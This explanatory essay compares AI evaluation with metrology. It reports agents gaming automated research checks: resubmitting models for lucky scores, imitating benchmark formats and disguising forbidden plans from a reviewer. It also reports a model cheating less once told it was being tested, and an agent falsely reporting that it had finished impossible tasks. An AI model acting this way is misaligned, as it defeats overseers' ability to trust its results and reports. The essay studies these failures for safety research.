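GPT-6 Astra graded every submission four times, and all four verdicts agreed on 90% of the criteria. This shows that the judge is repeatable, but a repeatable judge can still make the same error every time.

To test how much the results depended on the judge, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions that GPT-6 Astra had graded, using the same instructions, criteria and grading code. Opus passed 12 and Astra had passed 6. Opus passed seven that Astra had failed and failed one that Astra had passed. Each judge agreed with its own earlier verdicts on at least 93% of the criteria, but the two agreed with each other on only 82%. An error bar based on repeated grading by one judge would therefore leave out most of the uncertainty in the pass rate, and metrologists call the part left out dark uncertainty.

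The two judges gave different pass rates but ranked the groups of agents in the same order. Both found the fewest faults in the OpenAI agents' papers, more in the Anthropic agents' and the most in the open-weight agents'. The second judge, Opus, is an Anthropic model, so bias towards its own developer cannot explain why OpenAI came first both times. Compared with the first judge, Opus was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but with 30 submissions this could be chance. The judges also ran on different software, which may explain part of the gap in pass rates. Nobody has checked by hand the 438 verdicts on which they disagreed, so it is unclear which pass rate is closer to what a human expert would find.

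### What outsiders can inspect

Tracing a number requires the agent's files, and many developers of research agents do not release enough of them. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined the public record of 24 research systems in August. Developers had released code for 20 of the systems (83%), but random seeds or execution traces for only 9 (38%). A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, and a trace is a record of what the agent did. With only the code, a reader can rerun the method and get a somewhat different result, but cannot tell whether the published figure came from a typical run or the best of fifty.

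The survey's sample is small and includes a few systems from neighbouring fields such as chemistry. Two people coding the same papers agreed more often about which files were public than about some other questions, such as whether a system disclosed how it had selected its results. The contrast between code and traces is therefore among the survey's firmer findings.

Nine of the systems could use one experiment's results to choose the next without human help. In seven of these, the loop was a mechanical rerun, and in an eighth, only the developers vouched for it. The only system whose loop included an externally validated measurement predates language-model agents. Results with so little documentation would not count in a key comparison.

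### Safeguards in an automated alignment study

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied much stricter controls while the research was still under way. They asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence). Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each of their training methods could use one graphics processor for about half an hour.

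Before training, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, without results. The system locked this text and published it unchanged alongside the score, so the agent could not adjust its reasoning to fit the outcome. One monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test data, and another checked that the code did what the paper described. The agent then handed the trained model to a separate evaluator. The agent knew the names of the three to five benchmarks that determined its score but never saw their questions. It did not know that a further benchmark existed, and the operating system blocked access to its data.

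The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

In the deception example, honest replies rose from 80% to 86%, which closes 6 of the 20 percentage points, or 30%, of the gap to 100%. The evaluator combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score than an ordinary average when results are uneven. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40%, although the ordinary average is 57%.

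Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for exploiting flaws in a reward. The figure for deception was 82%. They warn that each figure is too high because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. Selection of this kind can account for most of a result. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe an Epoch AI study in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the researcher removed the selection that broke the rules.

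In the alignment study, the hidden benchmark is a good defence against this, because luck on the known benchmarks does not carry over to different questions. The top-scoring method still beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems, which would happen about once in a thousand studies if the methods did nothing. Chen and colleagues then used the hidden scores to choose one leading method for each problem, which made those scores slightly optimistic too. They tested the chosen methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. They also tested them with Petri, an automated auditor that invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour, and the treated models did better in almost every case. The Petri test is the cleanest because nobody had selected the methods by their Petri scores, though another Claude model acted as both auditor and judge.

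The best AI method also beat the best idea from experienced human researchers on all seven problems for which people submitted ideas. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers submitted only about four ideas per problem and could not revise them after seeing a score.

The check for side effects was supposed to reject methods that damaged a model's general abilities, but with only 200 or 300 questions per test, it could miss a loss of up to 11 to 13 points. The ability to follow instructions fell in all ten winning models, and on five problems it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Each model passed because its loss was within the margin of error. Pooling the results reveals the decline that the separate checks missed, since ten losses out of ten are hard to attribute to chance, even though some of the models shared a baseline.

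After the experiments, a monitor searched the agents' records for cheating, and Chen and colleagues count 39 confirmed cases among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a better score by chance. In 10 it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in 8 it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some cases belong to more than one group. One resubmission reached the top three on its leaderboard, but no cheating attempt became a reported method.

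Claude Opus 4.8 was the researcher, the monitor that approved the code and the reviewer that confirmed the suspected cheating. As a reviewer, Opus may well accept the same tricks it considers legitimate as a researcher, so the true rate could be above 2.4%. A monitor from another company would have been better, though correlated errors between leading models would limit the benefit. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to escape detection.

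Newer models may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The work took a few days, and peralice calls it very tentative. At first, peralice thought some of the graders' accusations were mistaken because the model's description of its solution sounded honest, but the numbers in the description differed from those in the code. Automatically comparing the description with the code, as the second monitor in the alignment study did, is meant to catch such mismatches.

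The five agents working on a problem could also see one another's methods and scores, whereas national laboratories avoid sharing theirs until everyone has reported. Sharing seems to help agents find a good method. In a single trial without the shared forum, they closed 17% of the gap on sycophancy instead of 23%. But 98% of the sycophancy methods used the same basic technique, and because the agents could see one another's work, their agreement is weak evidence that this technique is the best one.

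In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, this version scored 65% on Petri, close to the released model's 72%. Sonnet 5 was working to raise the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

### Judging research that has no score

The alignment study had benchmarks to decide which method was better, but the usual standard for a research proposal is the opinion of experienced researchers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well researchers agree with one another and how well models agree with them.

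Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety experiments. Four researchers scored each set of proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers they had not talked to, so agreement could not come simply from one person persuading another. Before the discussions, agreement was 53%. It rose to 68% for revised preferences held with strong confidence, and to 77% when the two proposals also differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. The final test contains 92 such pairs of proposals.

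The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, and most of the other models were close to chance. With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, so strong results on such tests don't guarantee good judgment about research.

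The 77% is an estimate, and it applies only to pairs on which researchers had strong opinions. Baig and colleagues removed the closer calls, for which the human standard may be hardly better than the models. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

People can be poor judges even when a right answer exists. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* describes a test in which specialists with doctoral-level training checked claims in AI-written research reports from their own fields. The researchers had hidden claims with known answers among them, and the specialists got only 60.8% of these right. They did much better when asked to settle disagreements. Whenever an AI fact-checker disagreed with an existing answer, it had to present evidence, and an expert compared that evidence with the original reasoning. After four rounds,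 accuracy on the hidden claims was 90.9%.

This arrangement could have gone wrong, because people tend to adopt an AI agent's choices, as Anthropic's trial with data analysts showed. The planted claims make the improvement credible, since the experts' agreement with the fact-checker would have risen just as much if the machine had been misleading them. The method needs claims that published evidence can settle, which usually rules out proposals for new experiments.

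On everyday research work, models still fall short of the standard that Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, expects of its employees. Epoch gives models tasks from its staff's own work, such as planning a research project, and grades the results against that standard. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

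Benchmark scores can overstate how well a model does real work. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Epoch's tasks require a model to gather context and use tools, as Epoch's employees do, but evaluating the results takes more work than running most benchmarks.

### The nearest equivalents of a key comparison

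Government institutes have tested the same AI models together, which resembles a comparison between national laboratories. An international network of AI safety institutes held its first joint exercise in November 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, hallucination and performance in several languages. A second exercise, led by Singapore, covered two open-weight models in ten languages. It kept the models and five categories of harm the same and used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The strength of the models' safeguards varied by language, as did how well an AI judge's verdicts matched those of human reviewers. A third exercise in 2025 tested agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity risks.

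These exercises were meant to improve testing methods, and the report on the third gives methodological problems more emphasis than the scores. They do not show how much two institutes' results would differ if both measured the same quantity. For example, a difference between Telugu and French results combines the effects of the model's behaviour, the translation and the judge.

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their internal tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved about as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more questions and got more of them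 wrong. Which company's models did better on that test depends on whether a refusal counts as a failure. In metrological terms, the companies exchanged travelling standards without agreeing on the measurand, the quantity to be measured.

| Exercise | What stayed the same | Blinding | Stated uncertainty | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilogram comparison, 2019 | Quantity, protocol and weighings at one pilot laboratory | Results confidential until all had reported | Full budget from every laboratory | Every result, by name |
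| Safety institutes, second and third exercises | Models and categories of risk | No blind submission mentioned in the summaries | None for individual institutes in the summaries | Joint reports, mainly on methods |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Models | None, since each company knew whose models it was testing | None for the difference between the two companies | A separate report by each company |
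| Two judges of agent-written papers, 2026 | Papers, instructions, criteria and grading code | Each judge graded separately | Repeated grading of some papers | Code, labels and derived data |

The last row comes closest to a proper comparison, although one research team ran the second judge and nobody calculated a reference value.

A newer case shows how much a score can depend on the test protocol. ARC Prize, a nonprofit, tested GPT-6 Astra on its set of unfamiliar puzzle games with two versions of the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard version, which lets the model keep notes of its choice, and 99.9% with one that also preserves its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. If two laboratories had each used a different version, their scores would have differed by about 37 points, and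 a consistency test would have wrongly suggested that at least one of them had made an error.

Outside testers can also change the thing they are measuring. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model that, with a separate layer of safeguards switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused all of them. The change was useful for safety, but it would have been a problem in a comparison between laboratories, as it would be if the owner of a travelling standard polished it partway through. A second laboratory that tested only the updated version would have found no fault.

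Evaluators can rarely be compared using published results. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. 96.5% of the entries lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, which makes it hard to tell whether a disagreement comes from a mistake or from a difference like the one between ARC Prize's two versions.

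Corrections can be equally hard to follow. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its announcement first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) found from archived copies of the page that the figure was 2% a few hours later. The rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol had also dropped, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI told Fortune that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. Both rates fell by two to three points, so a change in the measurement is a likely explanation, and the new figures may well be more accurate. In a key comparison in length measurement, the final report would have had to describe the error and its correction.

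### NIST's open questions and the case for releasing every answer

NIST, which takes part in the kilogram comparisons, also has a centre for AI standards that is trying to build a science of AI measurement. Keller, Steed and Bergman list the centre's open questions in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*. Some concern the measurand, such as how to tell whether a test of mathematics problems measures mathematical reasoning. Others are how to find and express the sources of uncertainty in an evaluation, how to validate AI judges, and how to compare or combine results from different evaluations. For mass, metrologists have for years compared and combined results using degrees of equivalence and weighted means. These formulas require a clearly defined measurand, and Keller and colleagues note that many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they have measured.

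*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish every question, reply and individual score along with the totals. This would make comparisons much easier. As a demonstration, the paper presents a public collection of more than 10.7 million replies from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. It uses the collection to find faulty questions and to check whether a benchmark's questions all measure the same ability, neither of which can be done with a single overall score.

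In the deception example, suppose two agents write separate scripts, and each labels 70 of the retrained model's 500 replies as deceptive. Both report 14%, but the individual labels might show that only 40 replies are on both lists, so the scripts disagree about 60. A researcher could read those 60 in an afternoon and probably find out why. Researchers also need the individual labels to calculate how strongly the checkers' errors are correlated.

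The main objection is that published questions can end up in the training data of later models. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* describes this problem as manageable compared with the harm of relying on scores that nobody can examine. But publishing questions does conflict with keeping benchmarks hidden, which protected the alignment study. An evaluator could keep the questions secret while a test is in use and release them when it is retired, but until then outsiders would have to trust the total score. The national laboratories do not face this choice, because publishing the measured mass of a kilogram standard does not change the standard.

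## Whether a safety assessment can rest on many AI-generated studies

A company deciding whether to deploy a new AI model has to combine results from many studies, like the 6-point cut in deception, into an overall safety assessment, a judgement of how likely the model is to be dangerous. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of this research and each generation of agents supplies the evidence that the next one is safe. They argue that the plan could leave researchers confident in a dangerous model even if the agents don't deliberately sabotage the research.

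### Errors that reviewers miss

Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, have a clear standard of success. Bowkis and colleagues call tasks without one "fuzzy". People do some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as recognizing a bus in a photograph, although they would struggle to write down the rule. The problem is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and a safety assessment contains at least two of these. One is judging how much substitute tests, such as tests of honesty, reveal about a model's behaviour elsewhere. Researchers need these substitutes because they can't safely give a powerful model a chance to do serious harm. Another is combining studies whose errors may be related.

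People make mistakes on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to find, partly because developers train agents on human approval. This training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so most of the remaining ones are those that reviewers miss.

Suppose reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones, and a batch of studies contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones. The reviewers catch 74 and miss 26. Further training then removes 60 of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. In the next batch, the reviewers catch 18 obvious and 2 subtle errors and miss 20. The research has improved, but reviewers who believe they still catch 74% of errors will conclude that only about 7 remain.

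Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming. Agents can produce far more studies than people can read closely, and some of their later arguments may be too hard for anyone to follow.

The evidence for this part of the argument is limited so far. Bowkis and colleagues cite results from spring 2026 in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing impossible coding tasks 29% of the time. This shows that agents produce misleading work, but the testers noticed it, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Their argument is a prediction about what will happen as tasks get harder to check.

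### Ten favourable studies

Combining the studies can lead to a wrong conclusion even if each study is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest the next model is safe but share an assumption, such as one theory of what drives an AI agent's behaviour. They give no figures, but invented figures show how much the shared assumption matters.

Suppose each study has a 90% chance of favouring safety if the model is safe and a 30% chance if it is not. A favourable study then multiplies the odds of safety (the probability that the model is safe divided by the probability that it is not) by 0.9/0.3, or 3. If the studies are independent, ten favourable ones multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Someone who began with even odds would then put the chance that the model is unsafe at about 1 in 59,000.

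Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, and that a dangerous model would then pass each study 90% of the time, as a safe one does. The probability that a dangerous model gets ten favourable results is

0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ = 0.0349.

For a safe model the probability is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349, so the ten studies multiply the odds that the model is safe by only about 10. Someone who began with even odds should still put the chance of danger at about 1 in 11.

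In general, if the assumption fails with probability f, then k favourable studies multiply the odds by

1 / [f + (1 − f)/3ᵏ],

which can never exceed 1/f.

| Favourable studies | Independent | 10% chance of a shared failure | 1% chance of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 27 | 7.5 | 21 |
| 5 | 243 | 9.6 | 71 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 10.0 | 99.8 |
| 100 | 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 10 | 100 |

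With a 10% chance of a shared failure, studies after the fifth add almost nothing. Research that cut this chance to 1% would help more than any number of further studies. This limit arises because the studies share an assumption. If each of the ten studies instead depended on a separate assumption with its own 10% chance of failure, together they would still multiply the odds by 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500.

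The shared assumption weakens unfavourable results only slightly. Each one divides the odds of safety by 0.7/0.1, or 7. If five of the ten studies are favourable and five unfavourable, the odds are divided by 69 when the studies are independent and by 62 when they share the assumption. A false assumption of this kind makes a dangerous model look safe but never makes a safe model look dangerous, so the studies can provide strong evidence of danger but not of safety. An assumption that caused false alarms would have the opposite effect.

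Dependence between real studies is harder to describe than a single shared assumption. It can link a group of papers even when no two of them are correlated, and it can change suddenly. For example, if a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every study that ruled this out fails at once. An assessor could simplify the problem by relying on a few key papers, but if an agent selects them, the assessment depends on the agent's judgement of which papers matter.

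### Who could do the combining

Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing Bayesian networks from safety engineering. These diagrams show which pieces of evidence depend on which causes, with a probability for each link. The calculation above uses a very small network, with a single hidden cause behind ten results.

Common methods are less careful. The rules for combining confidence in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) assume independent evidence, though the paper acknowledges that this is often untrue in practice, for instance when several metrics rely on the same dataset or AI model. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), reducing each proof to a single probability loses the information about shared premises, and in general three or more proofs cannot be combined correctly without it. Ten agents that each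 report 90% confidence would therefore also need to record which data and assumptions they used.

Telling an AI model to count each source once is an unreliable shortcut. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave four models six reports on a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports if their errors are uncorrelated, 1.7 if the correlation is 0.3, 1.3 if it is 0.6, and one if the reports are copies.

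When the errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities without being instructed how to count the sources. When told to count each source once, both followed the rule in all 744 cases, and their answers were then off by about 21 percentage points (root mean square). The same instruction made the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the errors were unrelated and better when the reports were copies. The right correction therefore depends on how strongly the reports depend on one another. Shao and colleagues stated this in the prompt, but an assessor of real safety studies would have to estimate it.

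*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. The human reviewers considered giving figures like the factor of 3 above, but left them out of their main findings, partly because the pieces of evidence overlapped and partly because the probabilities would have been highly subjective. They judged that the tests moderately supported narrow claims about the model's behaviour on the tasks tested, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in actual use. This avoids multiplying such factors into a spurious 59,000, but it also leaves whoever decides on deployment without an estimate of the risk.

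### Caution, checkable research and benchmarks

Some researchers reply that readers who know some AI-generated work is poor, but not which, will trust all of it less. A million agent-written papers might then change their minds only as much as a few thousand written by people. On this view, the main harm would be wasted effort rather than false confidence.

Discounting each study is not enough, though. If a reader lets each favourable study multiply the odds by 1.5 instead of 3, ten studies still multiply them by 58 and twenty by more than 3,000, although the shared assumption means that no number of studies should multiply them by more than 10. The reply works only if readers limit the total weight they give to the whole body of research. Readers may also be less sceptical than the reply implies, since the analysts in Anthropic's trial usually chose the option their coding agent favoured.

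A different answer is to start with research that people can check. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, April 2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work only has to improve a number. In sciences such as physics and biology, experiments and mathematics limit what researchers can plausibly believe. In philosophy or forecasts of the distant future, people can do little more than think and argue, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement. Carlsmith calls this last kind conceptual research.

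Much AI safety research is experimental, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating that part. Agents could then run many experiments on how to check the conceptual part. For example, researchers could test whether a supervision method lets people who don't know string theory reproduce recent results in the field with an AI's help.

Carlsmith also separates evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who cannot follow a string theory textbook can still look into its authors' reputation and how it was peer reviewed. With AI agents, evaluating the process includes studying how they generalize. If an agent trained on easy problems also does well on harder ones that people can still mark, that is some evidence about how it will do on problems nobody can mark.

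Experiments would catch many errors in individual studies, but they would not combine the studies into an overall assessment. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to turn varied evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. *Automation collapse* concludes that people who validate automated alignment research by testing it will still have to do the safety assurance themselves, much as they would for human-written methods. Evaluating the process that produced the studies can also introduce a new shared assumption. If an assessor trusts ten studies because the agent that wrote them did well on easier problems, and that record does not carry over to harder ones, all ten become unreliable together.

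Carlsmith's approach is stronger for finding danger. He points out that automated research could produce evidence of danger even if it never became good enough to solve the whole problem. In the ten-study calculation, unfavourable results also kept most of their weight as evidence.

Carlsmith proposes planting mistakes in research to find out how many the reviewers catch, and so do Bowkis and colleagues. This is a closure test of the review process. Its usual weakness is that people plant only mistakes they can think of. Bowkis and colleagues would have an agent plant them instead, which might produce some that no person would have thought of.

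In response to Bowkis and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, who ran the automated alignment study, argue that work on well-known failures such as deception is comparatively safe to hand to agents, because benchmarks chosen in advance, rather than open-ended human judgement, decide whether a fix works. They also found that improvements from optimizing for a single benchmark did not generalize, so they used several with different formats. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, the benchmarks disguised harmful requests in three different ways.

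This reply is convincing for the task of reducing a known failure, since the best methods also worked on hidden tests. It does not settle what a benchmark score implies about behaviour elsewhere, or whether the model has failures for which nobody has written a benchmark. If ten studies of deception use the same benchmark, they all depend on that benchmark being valid. Chen and colleagues envisage people choosing or building the benchmarks, so humans would still make this judgement. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to do this eventually, and a flaw in an agent's benchmark would then affect all later research that relied on it.

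### How far the comparison with metrology holds

The kilogram comparisons start from an exact definition of what the laboratories are measuring, but deception has no comparable definition. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which sets out research priorities based on a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, notes that AI tests often measure abstract concepts such as deception and power-seeking poorly. DeepMind's safety case similarly did not define "severe harm", so Barrett and colleagues had to choose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident.

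In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) argues that researchers can build the missing foundations. Psychologists already infer traits they cannot observe, such as intelligence, from patterns in people's answers. Measurement theory adds conditions that comparisons must meet before numbers can represent a property. For example, if model A is more capable than B and B is more capable than C, A must be more capable than C. Perrier proposes that researchers state what they are measuring, which numbers they use, how they assign them, and which changes to the numbers would preserve their meaning.

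The type of scale determines whether an average makes sense. The share of replies that contain a false statement is a proportion, so 20% is twice as much as 10%. A score for a model's tendency to mislead people may only rank models. Suppose model A scores 1 and 9 on two tests and model B scores 4 and 5. A has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. If the scores only express ranks, their square roots are equally valid, but they give B the higher average, 2.12 against 2. A weighted mean like the one used for the kilogram would therefore have no fixed meaning for such scores.

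Song and colleagues expect better metrology to reduce uncertainty and allow more reliable comparisons between AI systems. But their report and Perrier's paper both outline research programmes, and neither supplies a working scale for deception. Standardization could also do harm if every laboratory adopted the same benchmark, because they would all share its faults. The kilogram comparisons reduce this risk by letting each laboratory realize its own standard.

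AI researchers can use different methods, such as questioning a model, examining its internal activity, or training another model to have a known flaw and seeing whether their tests find it. Suppose two groups of five studies use different methods, and each group depends on its own assumption, with a separate 10% chance of failure. Ten favourable results then multiply the odds of safety by 93, instead of by 10 if all the studies shared one assumption. To get this benefit, the methods must differ in the assumption that might fail. For example, if researchers train a detector of deceptive internal activity on replies labelled by the agent's scoring script, the detector will learn the script's definition of deception.

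AI has an advantage over metrology in that a model's files can be copied exactly, whereas metal cylinders can lose mass in transit. Any number of laboratories can therefore test identical models at once. A deployed system is harder to keep constant, because it may also include tools, memory and safeguards. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind's safety case covered these or only the language model. They also point out that the case relied on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are actively trying to improve. Evidence about one model therefore applies to the next only to the extent that they are alike.

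A cylinder also weighs the same whether or not anyone is testing it, but a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 did. Developers can train a model to do well on a published test. Song and colleagues recommend evaluations in which the evaluators cannot directly access the model's parameters and the developers do not know which tests the evaluators run. This would make it harder for developers to prepare for specific tests, but the model would still receive every prompt and might still recognize that it is being tested.

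Metrologists have usually had time to correct their mistakes, as physicists did with Millikan's electron charge. But an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. Mistakes in research on making AI more capable are easier to recover from, because a company whose training run fails can usually try again. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* suggests that alignment may have few tasks where researchers can safely try something, observe the outcome and learn from it.

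Some such tasks exist for now. Bowkis and colleagues accept that researchers can test their methods on current models, whose misbehaviour is often easy to catch. But review is slow. Barrett and colleagues' six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on one round of comments on one safety case. A developer that released a new model every two months would have replaced the model under review before the reviewers finished.
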